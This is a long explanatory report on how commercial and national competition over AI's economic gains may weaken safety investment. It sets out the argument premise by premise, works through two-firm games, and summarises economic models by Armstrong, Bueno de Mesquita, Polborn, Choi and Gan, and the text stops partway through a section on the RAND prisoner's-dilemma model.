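# Competition for AI's economic gains and its effect on cooperation over safety

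## What the competition is about, and why it might weaken safety

Companies and governments compete for the money and power that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring, and a common argument is that this competition makes the technology more dangerous. A company that stops to test its product loses customers to one that doesn't. A country that regulates strictly may watch its industry move to a country that regulates loosely. If everyone relaxes safety to avoid such losses, everyone ends up with less safety than they wanted. The argument has many critics. Some think the race is largely a story companies tell to avoid regulation, while others accept that it is real and dangerous but still want to win it.

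### What there is to win

AI companies compete for revenue, and they have to risk large sums to earn it. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff. This cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, must earn such sums back before a rival's next model makes its own look dated.

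Countries hope AI will bring higher productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital, and strategic advantage, which includes stronger armed forces, better intelligence, and influence over other countries that come to depend on their models. The two goals are hard to separate. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine and predicted many overlapping races rather than a single race between the United States and China. The news site Defense One (2018) likewise argued that AI matters for national competitiveness well beyond the military.

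People who talk about "the AI race" usually conflate two contests. In the frontier race, developers compete to build the most capable models first. In the adoption race, countries and firms compete to put AI to use sooner or more widely than their rivals. Jane Munga makes this distinction in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), arguing that Washington is racing China to the frontier while missing a second race, over diffusion. She says African developers choose a model for its affordability and access.

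The race to build frontier AI and the race to adopt AI involve different countries. According to Bengio and colleagues, the United States produced 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2 percent, so most countries barely figure in the frontier race. Nearly all of them have a stake in adoption, though. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The races also affect different kinds of safety. Rushing frontier development shortens the testing of systems whose abilities nobody yet knows, while rushing adoption puts pressure on the rules for using AI in hospitals, banks and offices. A government could slow frontier development and still push hard for adoption, so evidence about one race doesn't automatically apply to the other.

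### What coordination on safety would look like

Rivals can coordinate on safety in three ways. The first is for companies to make promises. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out the precautions they plan to take as their models become more capable. Many of these frameworks contain "if-then" commitments, which are triggered by a dangerous capability. The conditional commitments that matter for competition instead bind a company only if its rivals make or keep a similar promise.

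A government can instead make rules for every company under its jurisdiction, through regulation or liability law, which lets injured people sue. Governments can also make agreements with one another, from declarations without legal force (which the international AI summits usually produce) to treaties with inspections. A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor at once, whether by law or by enforceable agreement.

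Cooperation over safety doesn't require AI developers to stop competing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while continuing to compete over research and products. Car makers, for example, all fit seat belts and still compete for customers.

### The argument, premise by premise

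Written out, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. The gains from AI are large.
2. Each actor's share of the gains depends on its speed relative to rivals.
3. Safety costs speed.
4. Part of the harm from an unsafe system falls on others.
5. So each actor spends less on safety than all of them would choose together.
6. So safety promises become conditional on what rivals do, and international agreements come out weak.

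The argument depends only on companies and governments expecting large economic gains from AI, because that expectation is enough to make them compete. The actual size of the gains is an empirical question.

The claim that speed decides who gets the gains is easier to doubt. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of going first: a company can keep its methods secret or patent them, lock in customers who find it inconvenient to switch, and buy up scarce chips, data and researchers. They also note that a company that goes second can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want, and know what the regulator will demand. Some of the business literature finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in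 which the advantage is at least moderate.

A related objection is that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott contrasts the moon landing, which clearly ended a contest, with AI development, which is continuous, and notes that there is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, the supposed goal. This weakens accounts in which one winner takes everything. It weakens the premise of a race less, because Askell and colleagues had already considered a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead without ever reaching an end point. Speed is still an advantage in such a race, as long as the gaps between companies are small and no leader has become entrenched.

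The speed-safety trade-off is the extent to which spending time, money or computing power on safety slows development or deployment. The trade-off is most concrete for computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that a chip used for serving customers, training stronger models or doing safety research is unavailable for the other two. Testing also takes weeks, during which a rival may release its model. Caution can also make the product worse, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but chose to wait, which had "real commercial consequences". He has an interest in presenting his company this way.

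Companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, since buyers prefer safe products and accidents bring lawsuits and bad press. Askell and colleagues accept this but still think companies face a trade-off between safety and speed. A company will make every safety investment that pays for itself. Safety spending beyond that point is a net cost, and the trade-off exists as long as the same money would have bought more speed elsewhere.

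Economists call this harm to others an externality. This report uses "shared risk" for AI harm that falls on rivals and outsiders as well as on whoever caused it, so that no single actor takes all of it into account. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a possible brake fault in more than 8,000 cars. The fault endangered buyers, who could complain and sue, but also pedestrians. With AI, the group of outsiders at risk may be very large. Liability helps only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns, even if the disaster it causes costs more. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

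Shared risk would exist without any race, because even a monopolist ignores part of the damage it does to outsiders. Gan separates this force from the contest for the prize of arriving first. In his illustrative scenario, the share of extra danger that each contributes varies considerably with the assumed chance of catastrophe. Making companies pay for damage addresses shared risk but does not change the prize.

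If one company gets ahead by testing less, its rivals have a reason to test less too. In this race to the bottom, each company lowers its standards to match or undercut its rivals, and the process can continue until winning is barely worth it.

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. Safety can still fall to a minimum, but that minimum is one most people can accept. Askell and colleagues also warn that a trap for companies is not always a trap for the public. A price war, for example, hurts companies but benefits shoppers. The argument about AI is therefore about competition where the law has not yet made companies bear the harm.

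The last step, from low spending to conditional promises and weak agreements, is the least certain, but it fits what people in the industry have begun to say. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. But Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that when Anthropic published the first policy tying stricter precautions to more capable models, its competitors followed within months. If he is right,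 companies sometimes copy each other's precautions too.

### Two firms, two games

A small example shows where the trap is and how easily it changes. Two AI companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers show how good the outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, so it goes fast, and B does the same for the same reason. Both end up with 2, when both could have had 3 by being careful. This situation is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

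Suppose only one number changes, and a company that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because it fears an accident with its own half-tested system.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast. This game is a stag hunt, sometimes called a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one with both companies careful and one with both fast. Which one they reach depends on what each company expects the other to do.

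Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much A must trust B before it makes sense for A to be careful. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff from being careful is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from being fast is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, which is exactly 1 higher at every level of trust, so assurances from B give A no reason to be careful. In the stag hunt, the expected payoff from being fast is 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, so being careful is better once *p* exceeds two thirds.

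Askell and colleagues think trust is one of five factors that favour cooperation. The other four in effect change the payoffs in the table. Suppose some arrangement raises the payoff for a company that is careful alone from 1 to 1.5. In the stag hunt, the trust it needs to choose careful falls from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, fast remains the better choice. Askell and colleagues call the stag hunt the easier problem because whatever solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not always the other way round. A common rule with a fine of more than 1 for going fast works in both games, because being careful then has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

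People who use these models disagree mainly about which game describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that states care about relative capability. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a state that pauses while the other continues always loses security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this reasoning leaves out the danger to the racer. A state that builds superintelligence alone might still start a war, lose control of the system or upset its own political order, so both the United States and China would prefer that neither build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes as in the second table, from best to worst: neither side racing, racing alone, both sides racing, and holding back alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios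 for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices.

The disagreement is largely about how dangerous AI is, and the players themselves may disagree about this. If A sees a stag hunt, but B thinks the danger is remote and sees a prisoner's dilemma, B goes fast whatever A does. A knows this and goes fast as well, so one unconvinced rival is enough to prevent cooperation even if everyone else is convinced of the danger.

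The tables leave a lot out. They omit the public, so an outcome that suits both companies may still carry more risk than outsiders would accept. Real companies can be more or less careful, can be careless without meaning to, and often can't tell whether a rival has kept its word. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of later retaliation gives them a reason to cooperate now. Repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma look much more like a stag hunt, which is why Askell and colleagues think single-round examples tend to be too pessimistic. The exception they give is if AI advances so quickly that a lead in one round settles the later ones, because there may then be no chance to retaliate.

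### How the argument developed, and how firm it is

Concerns about an AI race extend to the effects of talking about one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed both the race narrative and an actual race, and named corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict among the dangers. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the "arms race" story rests on a mistaken view of the risks from AI and creates new risks. More recently, a collection of essays from Cambridge University, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warns that the framing can become self-fulfilling.

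In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, set out an economic argument for why competition might weaken safety. They said it was still an open question whether AI development would produce a collective action problem at all, and how bad it would be.

Since then the argument has become a standard part of the literature on AI risk. In a textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class race dynamics as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes an entry for competitive dynamics. One contributor reported raising their scores after concluding that quite severe scenarios trace back to cut corners and pressure to deploy, while another was less certain about the international level. These sources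 show how widely specialists hold the view, but they add little evidence that it is true.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", for instance by losing market share while they run additional tests. Countries may face a similar choice, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. The report describes a plausible mechanism but does not estimate the size of its effect. It finds limited evidence that the safety measures several leading developers have adopted voluntarily are effective in the long term. It also lists drawbacks of international coordination, including long negotiations, less national control and less room to experiment with different rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is also cautious about the effect of competition.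 It argues that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, and that anyone who claims an effect has to establish it in the setting concerned.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

If a company shortens its tests or a summit ends in a vague declaration, competition could be the reason, but so could several other things. Competition was a cause if those involved would have acted differently without rivals.

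Some people don't believe in the risks. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) identifies a group in manifesto-style texts that it calls accelerationists, who see AI as a transformative force to unleash. An accelerationist would develop AI quickly even without competitors. So would a company that sincerely overrates its product's safety, which is easy to do when nobody can measure that safety well.

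Lobbying is harder to separate from competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. On this reading, companies dislike regulation for ordinary commercial reasons and use China as an excuse because it is effective. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, goes further and blames the companies for the race itself, because for years they stalled laws that would have bound them all. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the reverse, that race dynamics increase lobbying for deregulation. Both may be right, in which case lobbying is partly a rival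 explanation and partly one of the ways competition weakens safety.

Domestic politics can lead a government to loosen AI rules even without foreign competition. A new administration may drop its predecessor's rules because its voters dislike regulation, or because it wants to take a power away from regional legislatures. Ministers will often mention China anyway because it makes a stronger public argument, so their stated motives are weak evidence of their actual ones.

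Summit hosts have a large say in the agenda, and the forewords to the *International AI Safety Report* show how much their interests can differ. The British minister writes of trust, adoption and prosperity. The Indian minister, whose government hosted the 2026 summit, ties safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. A declaration that has more text on access than on dangerous capabilities may reflect what the host and its partners need most, rather than any country's fear of falling behind.

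Finally, an actor may have decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. Going fast brings medical treatments and higher incomes sooner, and delay harms people who would have benefited from them. In the two-firm example, such an actor values both companies going fast at 3.5, above the 3 for both being careful. The companies then face no dilemma. They race because they think racing is the better outcome, and a common rule would make them worse off by their own estimate.

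The kinds of evidence on these questions have different limits. An economic model shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and which assumption it depends on most, but not whether the assumptions fit any actual company. Laboratory experiments show how people respond to payoffs chosen by a researcher. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, though they had no shareholders and could not harm the public. Surveys record only what respondents believe. Statistics on revenue and productivity can show how large the gains are and whether early leaders keep them, but not which precautions were skipped to get them. The conduct of companies is the most direct evidence, but outsiders see the release date and seldom the internal debate before it. A summit text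 shows what governments were willing to sign, not what they would have signed without rivals. When a national law changes after a competitor's move, the timing suggests that competition played a part, but the change may have had another cause, such as an election. Estimates of what a country would lose by slowing down alone can show whether the fear of falling behind is reasonable, though they depend heavily on a guess about what the other countries would do in the meantime.

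## Economic models in which competition lowers safety

The two-firm tables allow only two choices, careful or fast. In richer models, competitors can be more or less careful, differ in skill and face any number of rivals. Competition can lower safety in every model below, but the models differ on whether more rivals lower it further and whether one company's restraint helps.

### Skill, precautions and knowledge of rivals

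*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

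A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The maximum µ determines how much capability matters. When µ is large, teams usually differ in capability by more than they could gain from dropping precautions. When µ is close to 0, all teams are about equally capable, so the least careful one wins and every team ends up taking no precautions.

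Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *d* × *se*/µ. But it also raises the chance of disaster by *d* in the cases it would have won anyway, so it loses *d*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). Every team chooses this safety level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

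Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

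In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, a result the paper describes as surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Teams without this information can't react in either way.

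More teams can make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if capability counts for a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The finding about knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. When everyone's capability is public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly decides the race. Public knowledge is therefore usually safer than private knowledge in their model, so *Racing to the Precipice*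 is a weak argument for keeping capabilities secret.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong's teams trade speed for safety without a budget. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

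Companies also expect to gain from reaching AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they still race even though they expect to lose.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each of two companies would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 50 by winning. A company racing alone creates a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, so it expects to gain 0.7 × 50 − 30, or 5. Its rival, which stayed out, expects to lose 30 because the catastrophe would hit it too. If the rival joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40 percent, but the rival has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. It then expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 − 40, or −25. That is better than −30, so it joins, and both companies now expect to lose 25. If neither had raced, both would have expected 0.

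The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that the research helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita adds that these executives may favour regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that applies to every company reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model can't show that this is their motive.

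Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that such a race stops only if developers themselves bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much private liability this would require. Liability has a limit, however, because no company can pay more than it owns.

Competition can lower safety even when companies don't calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that drift towards whichever strategy brings the largest gains. Skipping precautions makes a team faster but risks a disaster. In one example, a team that skips them is 1.5 times as fast. The teams would do better as a group by taking precautions if the chance of disaster is above 33 percent, but they learn to take them only if it is above 94 percent. Between those figures, most teams end up skipping precautions, although all of them would be better off if everyone took them.

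Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single company can do. If one company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing if outsiders can't see how the company divides its resources.

They also found that limiting computing power can make AGI less safe. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. When there are few companies, extra resources also make AGI safer, because each company can then pursue both speed and safety. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more careful.

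### The most reckless rival

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three authors, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, for example how much an AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of beating its rivals. But if any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

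The danger depends only on the loosest system, so a player that is more careful than its rivals weakens itself without making anyone safer. It does better by loosening its restrictions to match theirs. In any stable outcome where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. How loose these restrictions can become depends on the player keenest to win. Total recklessness by every player is always one stable outcome, since nobody gains from being the only careful player.

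Polborn finds that having two rivals can be worst for safety, and that adding more makes them less reckless, because with many players, loosening one's own restrictions a little is unlikely to change who wins. The result holds only if even the player most eager to win cares much less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe.

His formula shows how this works. Let π be the value of winning to the keenest player, measured against a catastrophe that costs 1, let *N* be the number of players, and let α show how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning. A set of restrictions can be stable only if loosening it by another 1 percent would cut the chance of survival by at least this percentage:

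α(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π))

A higher figure means that players tolerate more danger. With α at 1 and π at 0.1, the figure is 0.024 for two players, 0.022 for three and 0.016 for five. With π at 2, it rises from 0.25 for two players to 0.27 for three. Whether a third competitor increases the danger players tolerate therefore depends on the size of the prize relative to the disaster. The later paper also differs in that its companies divide a fixed pool of resources, while restrictions in Polborn's model only reduce strength.

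Governments face a similar choice over whether to deploy a military technology before they understand its risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states, one ahead of the other, that can each deploy now or wait until they have learned to reduce the danger. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is nearly level, it deploys early as a gamble for an advantage, and the shared danger falls if it catches up.

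A government that wants to preserve its lead for the sake of safety therefore needs to know how hostile its rival is and how far behind it is. Technical progress on safety may also help less than expected. If states have held back from the riskiest versions of a technology, they may deploy those versions once they become safer, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

### Releasing a product too early

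Competition also affects when a company releases a product it has already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two companies whose AI products may turn out to be unsafe. Each can release its product now, or beta test it for a period and then decide. Early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is not. But by then the product may have caused great harm, and the company bears only part of that harm. The company that releases first gets a larger share of the market.

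Suppose the tests are perfect, so that an early release teaches nothing the tests would not. One assumption of the model is that a company expects to lose money on an early release, leaving aside any later benefits. The two companies would therefore earn most together by waiting, but either may still release early to take market share from the other. They are more tempted to do so when their products rely on similar methods, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too, and a head start is worth more when there will be a competitor.

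Poor tests can have the opposite effect. When one company releases a product, its rival gains valuable information without taking the risk itself, so each may wait for the other to go first. Fewer products then come out early than would be best for the two companies together. In the model, competition causes harmful early releases when the chance that a product is unsafe seems modest. As that chance rises, the companies wait too long, and once it is high enough, neither would release early even without a competitor.

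In some cases, as in the stag hunt, it is stable for both companies to wait and also stable for both to release early. A company in this position releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

Liability can correct part of the problem. Choi and colleagues show that a company's interest in waiting to release matches society's when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If an accident costs 100 and the company pays 20, the interests match when consumers gain four times the company's profit. If consumers gain less than that, the company releases too readily and its liability should be raised.

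That rule aligns the companies' joint interest with society's, but each still wants to get ahead of the other. The remaining gap between each company's interest and society's closes only if being first matters less or the products become less alike, and governments have few ways to bring about either. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for regulating release directly, citing the European Union's AI Act as an example.

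### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

These models show the direction of competition's effect on safety but not its size. Gan tried to estimate the size in a scenario with three companies. The scenario covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

In Gan's model, each company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Gan fixes the share for safety research at 5 percent and lets each company choose the share for capability research. He assumes that companies in a race choose 50 percent, which gets them through the takeoff period in 18 months.

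Cutting that share delays the end less than one might expect. Quadrupling the computing power in research only doubles its pace. Total computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower company reaches the later stages with more chips. If *x* is the percentage that goes to capability research and *T* is the number of months, then with Gan's numbers:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)

If companies use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, the right-hand side is 2.83 and *T* is 18 months. At 25 percent, the right-hand side is 3.59 and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving the research therefore lengthens the period by only about four months. To extend it to 69 months, companies have to cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, which nearly stops it.

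In the model, the danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI rises with how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the danger at every later stage. But delay also adds danger, because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous system. Gan adds up the monthly rates of danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, and a value of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083.

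The last part is the prize for commercial leadership, which one of the three companies wins. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds. If all three arrive together, each has a one-third chance, while a company that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55 percent chance.

Gan can now calculate how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change. The only drawback is that profits arrive later, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.0025. A company deciding alone ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. It would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds 0.075. The total is about 0.083, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule. This higher threshold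 is why the companies stay at 50 percent.

| | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing carries a higher chance of catastrophe than a common rule, and the share of that gap explained by the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If companies first count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

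The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize. The danger therefore can't be neatly divided between the two forces, but the results do show that neither force alone would produce a race at 50 percent.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

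### What slows the race in Gan's model

Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a limit on all three. If one cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

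Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that a company's credible promise will slow its rivals, but in Gan's model a small cut may speed them up. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't react to a small cut. Real competitors' responses would depend on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

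More surprisingly, open source works as well as a common rule. If every company immediately publishes all its capability findings, both reasons to race disappear. No company can get ahead, and each faces the full danger its research adds, because that research speeds up everyone's progress. In practice, though, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is public. Even a short delay gives a company a head start and brings back part of the contest.

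Audits of safety work can reduce the danger without slowing the race. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on audits and controls, sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company gains as much from going faster as before. If every company in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the companies would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their work.

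A common rule also achieves less if governments won't wait long. If they let the rule delay the end by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

### Which assumptions do the work

The value of being first is among the most important factors in these models. In Gan's scenario, halving the benefit of a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. In the Toulouse model, a race to the bottom is less likely when the first company to release gains a smaller advantage. In Polborn's model, players are more careful when having the stronger technology has less effect on who wins. None of these studies measured the advantage of being first in the AI industry, so the models show what follows if it is large.

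Gan assumes the 75 percent figure rather than estimating it. He took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and treats it as the upper end of a range. He notes that the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though those figures don't assume a takeoff at full speed. When he sets the chance at 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second. The average is 44 percent, so ordinary shared risk then accounts for more of the danger than the contest does. When the chance is below about 12 percent, slowing down has so little benefit that companies would go faster than Gan's assumed speed even without a prize.

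Gan also assumes the race itself. He supposes that companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how much a head start must matter for that choice to make sense. His model therefore can't show that companies race because of the prize.

The benefit of delay depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If it didn't, a longer takeoff would only add months of danger, and there would be no reason to slow down, either for racing companies or under a common rule. The 69 months also depend on computing power continuing to double every six months. It would grow almost 2,900-fold over that period, allowing companies that have nearly stopped capability research to still complete the takeoff. The model leaves out the possibility that a rule slowing progress might also reduce investment in chips.

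Gan's common rule is the one that best suits the three companies, so it also doesn't account for the people a catastrophe would harm or the customers who would benefit from better models sooner. He also leaves out foreign competitors, although competition from abroad is the usual argument against slowing down.

The companies in Gan's model choose a research share at the start and keep it, so they can't retaliate when a rival speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms can sometimes sustain mutual restraint if they can adjust as they go.

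## Economic models in which rivals hold back

Competitors in economic models don't always race. Whether they do depends largely on how much one gains by speeding up while the other stays careful, and people who write about the United States and China disagree about the size of that gain.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*, from using AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, *x*, of being first. If either country accelerates,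 both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so that accelerating alone gains a country 0.2 × 60, or 12, before subtracting *c*. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each expects 70. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 72, so both accelerate and each expects 60. If *c* is 20, a country that accelerates alone expects only 62, so neither wants to accelerate first. But with either value of *c*, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because it loses *c* whether or not it accelerates.

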